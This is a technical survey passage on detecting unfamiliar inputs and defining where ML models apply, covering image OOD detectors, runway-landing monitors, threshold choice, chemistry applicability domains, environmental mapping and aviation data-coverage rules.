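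Detectors that use the logits have a different weakness, because they measure how uncertain the network is about which known class to choose. A network can be uncertain about a familiar image, such as an ImageNet photograph that shows several objects. Li and colleagues found that logit-based detectors distinguished such photographs from unfamiliar ones with an AUROC of only about 0.6. Conversely, networks assigned ImageNet classes with high confidence to pictures of striped textures, and the detectors did no better than chance on these.

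With the threshold set to accept 95% of ImageNet images, the softmax detector accepted an average of 66.5% of unfamiliar images across 14 networks and three collections. The largest network, trained on internet-scale data, did better but still accepted 45% to 56%, depending on the collection.

Training the classifier to be uncertain on a sample of unfamiliar images improved detection of most new classes, but reduced accuracy by over 10% on altered versions of familiar classes, which a user would want it to handle. Adding an "other" class helped only with images similar to the examples of that class. Li and colleagues trained a network on keyboards and porcupines, with cups and skyscrapers as "other". It recognised bottles and cans as "other", but not hamsters and mice.

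### Densities from generative models

A generative model learns to produce new images like those in its training set, and some also assign a density to any image. In 1994 Bishop suggested rejecting inputs to which a density model assigns a low density. *Do Deep Generative Models Know What They Don't Know?* (Nalisnick, Matsukawa and colleagues, 2018) tested this idea with Glow, a model whose density can be computed exactly. The table gives Glow's average score in bits per dimension, where a lower number means a higher density.

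| Training images | Test images | Bits per dimension |
|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10, animals and vehicles | CIFAR-10 | 3.464 |
| CIFAR-10, animals and vehicles | SVHN, house numbers | 2.389 |
| FashionMNIST, clothing | FashionMNIST | 2.958 |
| FashionMNIST, clothing | MNIST, handwritten digits | 1.833 |

In both cases the model gave the unfamiliar images the higher density. CIFAR-10 images have 3,072 dimensions, so the gap of 1.075 bits per dimension makes the density of a typical house-number image about 2³³⁰⁰ times that of a typical CIFAR-10 image. A rule that rejected low-density images would have rejected the familiar ones first. Nalisnick and colleagues found the same pattern in two other types of generative model. However, a Glow model trained on house numbers gave CIFAR-10 images the lower density. *Entropic Issues in Likelihood-Based OOD Detection* (2021) notes that the problem arises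 particularly when the unfamiliar images are simpler than the training images.

These models never generate the unfamiliar images, even though they assign them such high densities. Kamkari, Ross and colleagues (2024), in *A Geometric Explanation of the Likelihood OOD Detection Paradox*, explain this by the difference between density and probability. A region can have a very high density and still contain almost no probability if its volume is small enough. In a bell-shaped distribution with 100 independent variables, each with a variance of 1, the density at the centre is about 5 × 10²¹ times the density at a distance of 10. Yet nearly all samples lie at a distance of about 10, and fewer than one in a trillion lies within 5 of the centre.

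Kamkari and colleagues show that the same can happen near surfaces of low dimension. They therefore combine the density with an estimate of the intrinsic dimension around each image. The combined method matched or beat the best earlier detectors built on the same models. However, the original failure still has no agreed explanation, and *Resultant* (2024) calls its fundamental reasons unresolved.

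A more accurate density estimate does not always make a better detector. Li and colleagues illustrate this with familiar inputs drawn from a bell curve centred at 0 and unfamiliar ones from a bell curve centred at 2, both with variance 1. Scoring inputs by the true density of the familiar ones, which falls with distance from 0, gives an AUROC of 0.86. Treating lower numbers as more familiar gives 0.92. If the unfamiliar inputs were centred at −2 instead, the true density would still give 0.86, but the second rule would drop to 0.08. The best score to use therefore depends on the unfamiliar inputs, which is consistent with the theorems that rule out a universal detector.

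Real models showed similar effects. A density model of ImageNet features got steadily better at detecting one unfamiliar collection as its fit to the familiar data was made worse. A diffusion transformer, a modern type of image generator, detected photographs of plants and animals reasonably well but failed badly on textures.

### A perfect detector still misses errors

Li and colleagues also tested a language model that classifies whether one sentence follows from another, contradicts it or does neither. With a threshold that accepted 95% of familiar sentence pairs, the detectors accepted at least 95% of the pairs from another collection, drawn from image captions. Li and colleagues count this as a failure, but whether it was one depends on whether the model classified those pairs correctly. It may have been right about many of them, since the collection poses the same task with the same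 three possible answers.

Guérin and colleagues argue for judging monitors by how well they detect the inputs a model gets wrong, which they call out-of-model-scope. To test out-of-distribution detection by this standard, they paired each of three collections of familiar images with nine unfamiliar collections: three of new classes, three of familiar images that were brightened, blurred or pixelated, and three of adversarial images, which are altered slightly to cause errors. Testing two network architectures on the resulting 27 datasets gave 54 test cases.

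A simulated perfect out-of-distribution detector used the known origin of each image to reject every unfamiliar image and accept every familiar one. Even with new classes, its median recall, the share of the network's errors that it rejected, was below 0.93, so in most of these cases more than 7% of errors got through. Recall was lower still for altered and adversarial images.

All the missed errors were on familiar images, so recall depends on how common unfamiliar images are. Suppose a network is wrong on 7% of familiar images and on every image from a new class. If half the images are from new classes, the perfect detector catches 93% of errors. If only 1% are, it catches 13%, because most errors then occur on familiar images.

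The perfect detector also rejected many correct answers on altered images. Guérin and colleagues show that one network's accuracy on CIFAR-10 falls as the images get brighter, from 94% on the originals to 80% at a brightness factor of 2, 55% at 3 and 38% at 4. If all images at factor 2 are treated as out-of-distribution and refused, four correct answers are lost for every error prevented. At factor 4, the same policy rejects more wrong answers than correct ones. The images themselves don't determine the factor at which they stop being familiar.

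Guérin and colleagues then compared six real monitors and found that their ranking depended on whether the task was catching the network's errors or detecting unfamiliar (out-of-distribution) images. Outside-the-Box, which accepts an image if its features fall within boxes drawn around the training features, caught the largest share of errors but did not stand out in the same way at detecting unfamiliar images. Someone who chooses a monitor by how well it detects unfamiliar images could therefore pick the wrong one for catching errors.

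Guérin and colleagues also found a small improvement that uses the training labels. One of their networks misclassified 127 of its 50,000 training images, and some of these had unusual features that greatly enlarged the boxes. When they fitted a simple version of Outside-the-Box only to correctly classified training images, its average recall of errors rose from 0.75 to 0.77. Its precision, the share of refusals that were errors, stayed at 0.68 after rounding. Recall improved consistently across the 54 cases. The gain is limited because a network makes few errors on its own training images, and those errors give little information about where it will fail on new ones.

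### What detectors add to the model's own confidence

Detectors can still be useful despite these results. In the brightness experiment, accuracy fell as images moved away from the training data, so distance helps predict errors. When an image belongs to a new class, refusing to classify it always prevents an error, because a classifier trained only on cats and trucks has no correct label for a dog.

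*From Misclassifications to Outliers* (Li, Sha and colleagues, 2026) measures how much a detector adds when the user already has the softmax probability. The system accepts an image only if the softmax probability and the detector's score both pass their thresholds. The test mixes familiar images with images of new classes and counts every accepted image of a new class as an error. The table gives the selective risk averaged over all levels of coverage, where coverage is the share of familiar images accepted. The last column shows the result for the best detector tried in each case.

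| Familiar images | New classes | Softmax alone | Softmax and best detector | Reduction |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-100 | similar to familiar ones | 0.203 | 0.196 | 3% |
| CIFAR-100 | clearly different | 0.368 | 0.313 | 15% |
| ImageNet | similar to familiar ones | 0.241 | 0.226 | 6% |
| ImageNet | clearly different | 0.098 | 0.077 | 21% |

The detectors helped most with images that differ clearly from the training data. These figures are optimistic because the calculation uses the test results to choose the best pair of thresholds for each level of coverage, so adding a second score can never make the result worse. No single detector was best in all four rows. A detector used alone could be much worse than the softmax probability. In the first row, the Mahalanobis distance alone had an average risk of 0.340.

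For models that predict numbers, LLNL, a US national laboratory, likewise reports that low uncertainty does not always mean low risk. Its PAGER method combines an uncertainty estimate with a score for inconsistency with the training data. LLNL researchers are starting to use it in physics simulations where a fast learned model replaces part of the calculation. When PAGER signals a likely failure, the simulation runs the original physics code for that step. A false refusal then uses extra computing time, which is often easier to accept than getting no answer.

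### Monitors for aircraft landing

Dario and colleagues apply the error-based approach to a network that finds the runway in images taken during landing. They trained it on 6,410 synthetic images of 22 runways and tested it on 2,212 images of 79 other runways. They counted an image as an error if the network missed the runway or drew a box whose overlap with the true box was less than 70% of the area the two boxes cover together. By this strict standard, the network was wrong on 20.2% of the test images.

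They added three monitors. One checks whether the aircraft's position and orientation are within the declared range for landing. Another computes the image's brightness, saturation, entropy and amount of edges, and rejects the image if any of these is extreme. The third draws boxes around the network's internal features, using only correct detections from training, as Guérin and colleagues recommend.

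With all three monitors, the share of images that were misclassified but accepted fell from 20.2% to 10.5%. Another 31.1% of all images were classified correctly but refused. The table, calculated from the published rates, shows how selective the refusals were.

| Monitor | Images refused | Refusals that were errors | Error rate among accepted images |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0% | – | 20.2% |
| Position and orientation | 20.5% | 22% | 19.6% |
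| Image statistics | 19.1% | 21% | 19.9% |
| Internal features | 10.6% | 38% | 18.1% |
| All three | 40.8% | 24% | 17.7% |

The network would be wrong on about 20% of images refused at random. The first two monitors barely exceed this rate. The position monitor is meant to keep the system within its declared operating conditions, but the image statistics are supposed to show where the network lacks training data. On these images, they are almost no help in predicting where it fails. The monitor of internal features is clearly more selective, though it catches only a fifth of the errors.

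Dario and colleagues then corrupted the test images with fog, noise, blur and excess brightness. Under the lightest noise, the network was wrong on 31.9% of images, and the image-statistics monitor caught every error but refused 99.8% of the images. Under a medium level of frosted-glass blur, it refused 19% of images and caught only 16% of errors, slightly fewer than random refusals would have. Under the heaviest noise, the network was wrong on 82% of images, and the feature monitor caught only 6% of those errors because the noise also disturbs the features it relies on. They recommend using the image-statistics monitor first and the feature monitor on the remaining images, but conclude that all these monitors still refuse too many correct answers for safety-critical use.

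Another approach checks whether the network has detected the information required to answer. Valentin, Bruvik and colleagues (2026), in *Mechanistic Interpretability for Learning Assurance of a Vision-Based Landing System*, use a vision transformer that locates the corners of a runway. The network divides the image into 256 patches and represents each by 384 numbers. The researchers break down each patch's representation into a combination of at most eight recurring patterns, which they call atoms, from a set of 512.

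The images come from four sources, including a flight simulator and satellite maps. Atoms that appear at similar rates in all four count as content, such as runway edges and markings, while those concentrated in one or two count as style, such as colours or rendering artefacts. About 82% of the weight in the network's final step is on content atoms.

The monitor adds up positive weights for the atoms it finds in the image and refuses unless the total is high enough. It therefore refuses images without recognisable runway features by default. One version uses only 34 atoms, of which 78% are content, and distinguishes image crops that contain the runway from runway-free crops of the same images with an AUROC of 0.96.

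Valentin and colleagues also call their method out-of-model-scope detection, but they use the term differently from Guérin and colleagues. They test whether a runway is present, and the network can still misplace the corners when it is. On half of the test images with a runway, the network's average error was more than 1.9 pixels. For a typical approach, an error of over two pixels can shift the estimated position by hundreds of metres. Reliance on content atoms does not predict accuracy well either. A version of the network trained from scratch put 80% of its weight on them, almost the same as the main version, but its mean error was 7.4 pixels, compared with 4.4 for the main version. The monitor may still help catch images in which the task is impossible.

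Runway corners also have to fit the known shape of the runway. *Predictive Uncertainty for Runtime Assurance of a Real-Time Computer Vision-Based Landing System* (2025) uses this to check the network's output without estimating any region of inputs. It measures how far the predicted points deviate from a geometrically possible view. On ordinary images, these deviations closely follow the distribution that theory predicts, so an unusually large one suggests an error. The paper tests the check on artificial errors that place points at the runway's far end 184 metres in front of their true location. The check can miss errors that move all the points consistently, as if the aircraft were somewhere else.

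### Choosing a threshold without examples of failure

AUROC compares scores without setting a threshold, but a working monitor needs one. In *Can we Defend Against the Unknown?*, Dang, Delmas and colleagues (2024) studied how to choose it when nobody knows what kind of unfamiliar input will appear. They tested each of 24 combinations of dataset, network and monitor on nine threats, which covered new classes, altered images and adversarial attacks. For each threat, they tuned the threshold on each of four sets of images: familiar images alone, familiar images with examples of the threat, familiar images with the eight other threats, and all of these together.

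Examples of the actual threat, combined with familiar images, gave the best thresholds. If the threat was unknown, adding the eight others did not help. The best choice was then to use familiar images alone and maximise the g-mean,

g-mean = √(share of errors refused × share of correct answers accepted).

A threshold that refuses everything accepts no correct answers, so its g-mean is zero. The more common F1 score, which combines recall and precision, doesn't rule out such thresholds. In early trials, thresholds chosen by F1 refused every test image in 116 of 864 cases. Dang and colleagues also tested the widely used rule of accepting 95% of correct answers. That rule refused fewer correct answers than the g-mean threshold, but it also caught fewer errors and gave a worse balance overall.

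In one example, a Mahalanobis monitor protects a CIFAR-10 classifier from an adversarial attack. The monitor rejected 91% of errors and accepted 68% of correct answers when its threshold was tuned on familiar images. Adding the other threats to the tuning set reduced the errors rejected to 61% and raised the correct answers accepted to 84%. Those threats ranged from barely visible changes that caused errors to obvious changes that the network handled well, so the scores of correct and wrong answers overlapped widely.

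Tuning on familiar images still requires their true labels. The g-mean also weights the two shares equally, regardless of how harmful a missed error is or how common errors are. If the threshold in the example kept the same two shares, 1% of accepted answers would be wrong when the network is wrong on 7% of inputs, and 12% would be wrong when it is wrong on half of them.

Thresholds tuned on one kind of unfamiliar image can also work less well on another. Li, Sha and colleagues tuned their two thresholds for a CIFAR-100 classifier with CIFAR-10 as the unfamiliar images, then tested them on handwritten digits. The tuned system required a softmax probability of at least 0.927 and reached an F1 score of 26.0 out of 100. The best thresholds for the digits would have raised the score to 31.9 by lowering the required probability to 0.371 and loosening the detector's threshold.

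## Practice in chemistry, mapping and aviation

Chemical regulators and aviation authorities already expect developers to state where a model applies, and many makers of environmental maps state this voluntarily. The inputs in these fields are often short lists of measured quantities, so the boundary of the region where a model applies is easier to draw, and to compare with the model's errors, than it is for models that take photographs.

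### Leverage and distance in chemistry

Chemists use models to predict a compound's properties, such as its toxicity, from numbers that describe its structure. In 2004 the member countries of the OECD, an intergovernmental organisation whose work includes common rules for testing chemicals, agreed on five principles for models used to support regulation. Under the third, a model needs a defined domain of applicability. The OECD did not prescribe a method for defining this domain, and chemists have used many.

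A common one is leverage. For a new input x and a table X with one row per training input, it is

h = xᵀ(XᵀX)⁻¹x.

Khurshid and colleagues describe leverage as a measure of how far an input lies from the centre of the training data, based on the Mahalanobis distance. In linear regression, if the noise in the recorded answers is independent and has the same variance everywhere, the leverage h times that variance is exactly the part of the prediction's variance that comes from estimating the coefficients. If the matrix of training inputs, X, has n rows and p columns, including a column of ones for the intercept, the average leverage of the training inputs is p/n. A widely used rule rejects new inputs whose leverage is more than three times this average.

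Like the convex hull, leverage classes the middle of the data as safe even if it contains no training inputs. With the six training inputs used earlier, the leverage is 0.21 for B in the empty space, 0.41 for A just below the foot of the L, and 0.76 for C next to the isolated point, so B looks the most typical. The rule accepts all three because their leverage is below its cutoff of 1.5.

Distance rules avoid this problem by comparing a new input with its nearest neighbours in the training set. Khurshid and colleagues tested several of these rules against leverage and measures that use the model itself. One such measure is the standard deviation of predictions from several models of the same type, each trained on a different random resample of the training data. This ensemble spread is a practical counterpart to the version space, because both use disagreement between plausible models as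 a warning.

They used seven types of regression model and five public datasets. For each measure, they sorted the test inputs from most to least trusted and added them in that order until the average error exceeded a strict limit. The table gives the percentage of test inputs included, averaged over the models.

| Measure | California house prices | Boston house prices | Building energy | Abalone | Wine quality | Average |
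|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ensemble spread | 48 | 68 | 75 | 67 | 53 | 62 |
| Leverage | 68 | 60 | 27 | 58 | 27 | 48 |
| Distance to fifth-nearest neighbour | 36 | 72 | 30 | 54 | 40 | 46 |
| Angle to nearest neighbours | 5 | 10 | 62 | 5 | 32 | 23 |

Ensemble spread did best on average, but not on every dataset. The angle between inputs was nearly useless for house prices but ranked second among these four measures for building energy.

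Khurshid and colleagues also tried a Bayesian neural network, which has a probability distribution for each weight and so gives a range of predictions. Using the spread of those predictions as the measure, they kept 45% of the test inputs when assessing other models and 68% when assessing the network itself. This is consistent with competence being specific to each model, but under this scoring more inputs are also kept when a model is more accurate, so accuracy may explain some of the difference. The test inputs were a random 30% of each dataset, so the results show how well the measures rank ordinary inputs, not how they handle unfamiliar ones.

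### Setting a density cutoff from a model's errors

Schultz, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *A General Approach for Determining Applicability Domain of Machine Learning Models*, start from a kernel density estimate p̂ of the training inputs and convert it into a dissimilarity score:

d(x) = 1 − p̂(x) / (largest p̂ at any training input).

The score is 0 at the training input with the highest estimated density and 1 where the estimated density is zero. The kernel drops to zero at a fixed distance, so an input scores exactly 1 if no training input lies within that distance.

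To find a cutoff, they need to know where the model fails, including on inputs unlike the training data. Ordinary cross-validation, which repeatedly holds out a random part of the data and tests a model trained on the rest, supplies mostly familiar inputs. Schultz and colleagues therefore also divide the data into two or three clusters and hold out an entire cluster at a time. They then label the held-out inputs as in or out of domain, using three definitions based on the model's output:

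1. A single prediction is in domain if its error is smaller than the average distance of the training answers from their mean.
2. A group of inputs with similar d is in domain if its root mean squared error is smaller than the standard deviation of the training answers.
3. A group is in domain if the model's uncertainty estimates for it are good enough.

Under the first two definitions, a group is in domain roughly if the model beats a guess that always gives the average answer. The third definition uses each error divided by the model's uncertainty estimate, z = (y − ŷ)/σ. If the uncertainty estimates are right, the z values should follow a bell curve with mean 0 and standard deviation 1. Schultz and colleagues measure the area between the cumulative distribution of the z values and that of the bell curve. The group is in domain if this area is smaller than it would be for the average guess,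 with the standard deviation of the training answers as its uncertainty. The test depends on how well the uncertainty estimates match the errors, so a group with large errors can pass and one with small errors can fail.

The cutoff on d is the value with the highest F1 score. Precision is the share of accepted inputs that are in domain, and recall is the share of in-domain inputs that the boundary accepts. Schultz and colleagues tested four types of model on four materials datasets and one synthetic dataset. The table shows the results for random forests under the first definition.

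| Predicted quantity | In domain, all inputs | In domain, accepted inputs | In-domain inputs accepted |
|---|---|---|---|
| Energy needed for an impurity to move through a metal | 57% | 96% | 89% |
| Embrittlement of irradiated steel | 74% | 74% | 100% |
| Strength of steel | 64% | 64% | 100% |
| Superconducting temperature | 62% | 62% | 100% |
| Synthetic function | 73% | 93% | 86% |

The boundary worked very well for impurities and for the synthetic function. For the other three, the cutoff with the highest F1 score accepted practically every input, so it offered no protection. The same happened in seven of the 20 combinations of model and dataset. For superconductors, the F1 score was 0.77, which a rule that accepts everything would also get. In the image experiments of Dang and colleagues, choosing thresholds by F1 sometimes led to refusing everything. F1 can fail in the opposite direction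 there because it measured how well the threshold found errors, while here it measures how well the cutoff finds acceptable predictions.

In all 20 combinations, selecting predictions by density still gave higher precision than accepting every prediction, by 8 to 48 percentage points when averaged over all possible cutoffs. Schultz and colleagues suggest choosing a lower cutoff when precision is too low, although this also rejects more good predictions.

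Under the second definition, one cutoff separated the groups perfectly in 16 of the 20 combinations. This task is much easier because averaging removes the chance variation in single errors. Schultz and colleagues chose and scored the cutoff on the same held-out data, which they acknowledge can lead to overfitting. Predictions below such a cutoff are acceptable on average, but any one of them may be poor. Under the third definition, separation was perfect in only nine combinations, and in two others the density did slightly worse than accepting every prediction.

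Beating the average guess is a lenient standard. Schultz and colleagues tightened the tolerance for errors on individual predictions to a quarter of its original value for the random forest on synthetic data. The best cutoff on d then fell from 1.00 to 0.74, and precision was still 97%. At a hundredth of the original tolerance, precision dropped to 19%. Inputs with tiny errors had similar densities to inputs with slightly larger ones, so the boundary could identify large errors but not small ones.

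They also shuffled the synthetic answers so that these no longer had a relation to the inputs. The training inputs, and therefore the density estimate, stayed the same, but the model now did worse than guessing the average answer at every density. Anyone with the measured errors could easily see that no cutoff would work, but a user with only the density would have drawn the same boundary as before.

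A fourth definition relies on chemists' judgement about which materials resemble the training data. For instance, Schultz and colleagues label noble gases as out of domain for a model trained on impurities in certain metals. The density agreed well with such labels for steels, but less well for impurities. A cutoff strict enough that 95% of the accepted impurity systems came from chemically related groups accepted only 20% of the related systems. Lanthanides, which are labelled out of domain, were closer to the training data than expected. Nobody had measured the correct values for the additional impurity systems, so these labels cannot show whether the model would have failed on them.

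A material that seems new to a chemist may still resemble the model's training data. Schultz and colleagues cite an earlier study which found that many tests described as extrapolation used inputs from regions with plenty of training data. Good results on such tests show that a boundary drawn around familiar chemical groups can exclude many correct predictions, but they do not show that a model works far from its data.

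### The area of applicability in environmental mapping

Ecologists and soil scientists often measure a quantity at a few hundred sites and train a model to predict it everywhere else from climate and satellite data. Field sites tend to cluster in well-studied regions, so a global map can include many environments that the model has never encountered. In 2021 Meyer and Pebesma proposed marking the part of the map where the model applies, which they called its area of applicability. Schumacher, Knoth and colleagues (2025), in *Estimation of local training data point densities*, describe the method as follows:

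1. Rescale each variable by subtracting its mean and dividing by its standard deviation.
2. Multiply each variable by its importance in the trained model, so that variables the model hardly uses have little effect on distances.
3. For each new location, find the distance to the nearest training site in this rescaled space, and divide it by the average distance between training sites. The result is the dissimilarity index.
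4. Calculate the same index for every training site, but use the nearest site in a different fold, which is one of the groups that cross-validation holds out in turn.
5. Remove outliers from these values and use the largest remaining one as the threshold. A location belongs to the area of applicability if its index does not exceed the threshold.

An outlier is a value more than 1.5 interquartile ranges above the 75th percentile. If a quarter of the training sites have an index below 0.2 and a quarter have one above 0.4, the interquartile range is 0.2 and any value above 0.7 is an outlier.

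In the rescaled space, this area contains every point within a fixed distance of a training site. That distance is roughly the largest at which cross-validation tested the model, so the average error from cross-validation should also apply inside the area. That error can still be large, and a user has to decide separately whether it is acceptable.

Like other unions of balls, the area of applicability does not show how many training sites are nearby. Schumacher and colleagues therefore count the training sites within the threshold distance and call this count the local point density. It is zero outside the area of applicability.

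They tested both measures on an invented quantity calculated from six climate variables across Europe, so they knew its true value at all 82,405 locations. They trained a random forest on 100 sites, either chosen at random or grouped in ten clusters, with 19 climate variables as inputs. They used cross-validation to predict how the error varies with each measure, then compared these predictions with the true errors of groups of similar locations. The last two columns of the table give R² for this comparison, where 1 means perfect agreement.

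| Training sites | Map inside the area | True error, whole map | True error, inside the area | R², dissimilarity index | R², local point density |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Random | 90.1% | 0.10 | 0.044 | 0.57 | 0.74 |
| Clustered | 96.1% | 0.11 | 0.078 | 0.40 | 0.71 |

These figures imply that the tenth of the map outside the boundary accounted for about four fifths of the total squared error with random sites, and that the excluded 4% accounted for about half with clustered sites. Inside the boundary, local point density predicted errors better than the dissimilarity index did. Errors were larger than the cross-validation average where the density was low and much smaller where it was high.

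The simulation suits these methods because the invented quantity depends only on the climate variables and has no noise. Most errors therefore come from gaps in the training data. Schumacher and colleagues expect a weaker relation where important variables are missing or the data are noisy. They add that one training site can be enough where the quantity barely changes, and that many sites do not guarantee a good prediction.

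They then mapped the number of plant species across South America from 703 sites. In the western Amazon, the dissimilarity index was low, but the local point density showed that only a few similar sites supported the predictions. Cross-validation suggests that errors are larger there. Nobody has counted the species everywhere, so the true errors are unknown.

The threshold depends on how the user divides the sites for cross-validation. If the sites are clustered and the folds are random, the nearest site in another fold is usually in the same cluster, so the measured distances are small, the cross-validation error is low, and much of the map falls outside the area. If the folds resemble the real task of predicting far from the sites, the distances and the error are larger, and more of the map falls inside the area. Schumacher and colleagues recommend folds in which the distances to the training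 sites match those on the final map.

### Declaring the domain first in aviation

Aviation engineers usually work in the opposite direction, first declaring the conditions in which a system must operate and then collecting data to cover them. *Data-centric Operational Design Domain Characterization for Machine Learning-based Aeronautical Products* (Kaakai, Adibhatla and colleagues, 2023) describes these conditions by the permitted values of parameters, including those for the environment (such as temperature and wind), the aircraft's state (such as altitude and speed) and the health of its components.

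One example from aviation is a model used during take-off. The system that contains it must work at speeds up to Mach 0.4 and altitudes from 1,300 feet below sea level to 15,000 feet above. There are too few recorded take-offs below sea level to train a model, so the engineers restrict the model to sea level and above. The system needs some other way to handle lower airports. A method that estimated the model's domain from the data would also have excluded those airports, but it would not have shown that the system still has to operate there.

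A declared domain can also be wrong. In the same example, heavy cargo aircraft often exceed Mach 0.4 at take-off, so the engineers may discover in operation that they set the limit too low. Engineers can also leave a parameter off the list. Kaakai and colleagues use the term "novelty" for inputs that lie inside the declared domain but would have been outside it if the engineers had included the missing parameter. If the list omitted ice, for instance, a flight through icing conditions could have an ordinary speed and altitude, and no amount of data about the listed parameters would reveal the difference.

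In a 2024 concept paper on machine learning, the European Union Aviation Safety Agency (EASA) says developers should use the declared domain to guide how they select training data and monitor data in use. The data should be complete, meaning they cover the whole domain, and representative, meaning they are an independent sample from the right distribution. A dataset with one example of every condition can be complete without being representative, while a representative sample may miss rare conditions.

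EASA suggests checking completeness by dividing each parameter's range into intervals and counting the data points in every combination of intervals. It suggests checking representativeness with standard statistical tests that compare the data with the expected distribution. EASA acknowledges that such parameters may be too crude for images, since nobody can list every possible background. For images, it describes a detector that should rate familiar datasets as likely and unfamiliar ones as unlikely. Developers can test this detector without labels, so the test does not show whether the model's answers are right.

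EASA gives no numerical thresholds for completeness or representativeness and says that experts must judge completeness case by case. MLEAP Consortium's *Machine Learning Application Approval* (2024), the final report of a research project for the agency, supports this caution. It identifies more than 15 factors that affect the two properties. The researchers tested methods on aircraft collision avoidance, images of aircraft damage and recordings of air traffic control. None could isolate even some of these factors, and all required expert analysis.

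These expectations are becoming formal rules. In November 2025 EASA proposed detailed specifications for trustworthy AI in aviation, in response to the European Union's AI Act. According to Aviacionaldia's *EASA publishes its first regulatory proposal on artificial intelligence in aviation* (2025), the agency planned a second proposal for 2026 that would apply the general framework to each aviation domain's regulations.

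### Checking that data cover the domain

*From High-Dimensional Spaces to Verifiable ODD Coverage for Safety-Critical AI-Based Systems* (Stefani, Christensen and colleagues, 2026) turns the demand for completeness into a procedure. It considers two geometric measures of coverage from Hirschle and colleagues. The first uses the convex hull of the samples, regardless of how many samples lie inside it. In a square domain, four samples at the corners would give full coverage even if the rest of the square were empty. The hull also becomes hard to compute with many parameters. The second measure places a sphere around every sample, and its result depends heavily on the radius. Coverage can even exceed 100%. For example, if a domain runs from 0 to 1, intervals of radius 0.3 around samples at 0, 0.5 and 1 together cover everything from −0.3 to 1.3, which is 1.6 times the length of the domain.

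Stefani and colleagues instead divide the domain into cells and require at least one tested scenario in each. They applied this to VerticalCAS, a system that advises pilots to climb or descend when another aircraft, the intruder, comes close. Its inputs are the relative altitude, the vertical speeds of both aircraft, the time until their closest approach and the previous advice. Dividing these into 100, 32, 32, 60 and 9 intervals respectively gives 55,296,000 cells. They reduced the number to 192,000 by assuming that the intruder flies level and leaving out the previous advice.

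They next removed cells that they considered impossible or uncritical. The pilot's aircraft can climb or descend by at most 3,200 feet per minute, and a near collision means passing within 100 feet vertically. With τ seconds left, a near collision is therefore possible only if the relative altitude is at most

100 + (3,200/60) × τ feet.

At ten seconds, this limit is 633 feet. After about 26 seconds, it exceeds 1,500 feet, the largest relative altitude in the domain, so it excludes nothing. The researchers also removed every cell in which the two aircraft are moving apart vertically. Together, these steps reduced the number of cells by 60.2%, to 76,416.

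According to Stefani and colleagues, the reduction keeps every combination that matters for safety. This is true of the first step as long as the intruder flies level, but not of the second. Suppose the intruder is 20 feet above the pilot's aircraft, which is descending at 100 feet per minute, and the closest approach is five seconds away. The vertical gap is growing, but the aircraft will still pass only about 28 feet apart, well within the 100-foot limit. Bad advice could also turn an aircraft that is moving away back towards the intruder. To keep all such cases, the procedure would have to remove fewer cells.

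The 1.97 million states recorded in the existing simulations fell in only 2,001 of the 76,416 cells in the remaining space, or 2.62%. The researchers had not designed these simulations to fill the domain. The procedure is mainly useful for listing the empty cells, which engineers can turn into new test scenarios. Stefani and colleagues stress that a covered cell is not necessarily safe. The system may have given the wrong advice in the scenario tested there, or may give it elsewhere in the same cell.

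A companion study, Stefani, Christensen and colleagues (2026), *Coverage-Driven Verification for Safety-by-Design in AI-Based Collision Avoidance Systems*, examines representativeness. It compares the recorded values of each parameter with a target distribution, which the researchers mostly chose from expert knowledge. The chi-squared test, one of the tests EASA suggests, proved unsuitable. If the proportions in each interval stay the same, doubling the number of samples also doubles the test statistic χ². With so many samples, the test rejects even negligible differences. The researchers therefore used two other measures. One is the Kullback–Leibler divergence,

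D = Σ P(i) × log(P(i)/Q(i)),

where P(i) and Q(i) are the target and observed shares in interval i. The other is Cramér's V, which is √(χ²/n) for n samples. Both are zero when the two distributions match.

For relative altitude, the data filled 89.65% of the intervals, but most values lay within 500 feet of zero, while the target distribution spread across 2,800 feet on either side. The divergence was 1.04, and the researchers count 0.5 or more as a failure. Data can therefore cover most of the intervals and still differ greatly from the target in how often each condition occurs. For time to closest approach, the data filled every interval and the divergence was only 0.0002.

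Relative altitude scored much better on Cramér's V, and the researchers rated it as good. However, the published values of V are hard to reconcile with the formula. When a distribution is close to its target, the divergence is approximately V²/2. For the horizontal distance between aircraft, the published divergence of 0.024 implies a V of about 0.22, ten times the published 0.021. The favourable ratings may therefore come from a difference in scaling.

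Checking parameters separately also misses gaps in their combinations. In the companion study, the data filled 64% to 100% of the intervals for each vertical parameter. In the completeness study, which used somewhat different ranges, the recorded states filled only 3.36% of the 192,000 combinations.

### Variables, errors and thresholds

These methods work best with few variables. When Schultz and colleagues increased the number of features in the impurity dataset from 25 or 50 to as many as 1,000, the F1 score fell by about 0.09. The extra features barely improved the model's predictions but affected the distances between inputs. In aviation, each new parameter multiplies the number of cells. If the intruder in the VerticalCAS example could also climb and descend, the number of cells would rise from 192,000 to more than six million.

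The variables must also be the ones that determine where the model fails. The mapping simulation was designed so that climate did this, but in the runway experiment of Dario and colleagues, the aircraft's position and orientation were poor predictors of which images the network would get wrong.

Chemists and map-makers can check whether their boundary is useful for a particular model by measuring the model's errors. If nearly all the errors lie outside the boundary, they have a reason to trust it, and if errors are as common inside as outside, they can discard it. The aviation measures of completeness and representativeness use only inputs, so they cannot provide this check. EASA also expects developers to verify the model's performance, and these tests are more informative when the data cover the whole domain.

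A threshold that works for one model seldom suits another. Schultz and colleagues used the same density score with four types of model that predict the strength of steel. Under their second definition, the best cutoff for this score, d, was 0.43 for support vector machines, 0.78 for linear regression, 0.85 for random forests and 0.88 for neural networks. The score depends only on the inputs, so a material with a score of 0.6 is outside the boundary for the support vector machine but inside it for the other three models. Setting a new threshold for each model requires held-out inputs with known answers.

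## Studies of language models and their training data

Chemists and map-makers can describe an input by a few measured quantities and calculate how far it lies from their training data. A language model learns to predict the next token, a word or part of a word, from all the tokens before it. Its input is a text of any length, and researchers have no agreed way to measure the distance between two texts.

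### Words, phrases and whole prompts

Whether the training data contain a prompt depends on whether one counts whole sequences or single words. With a vocabulary of 50,000 tokens, there are about 10⁹⁴ possible sequences of 20 tokens, and a training text of ten trillion tokens contains at most 10¹³ of them. Most of the possible sequences are nonsense, but few sensible prompts of this length will have appeared word for word either. Yet a text of that size contains almost every word in use. The support in the strict sense is no more useful, because it includes every text that the sources of the training data had some chance of producing, which for the web as a whole is nearly any sensible prompt.

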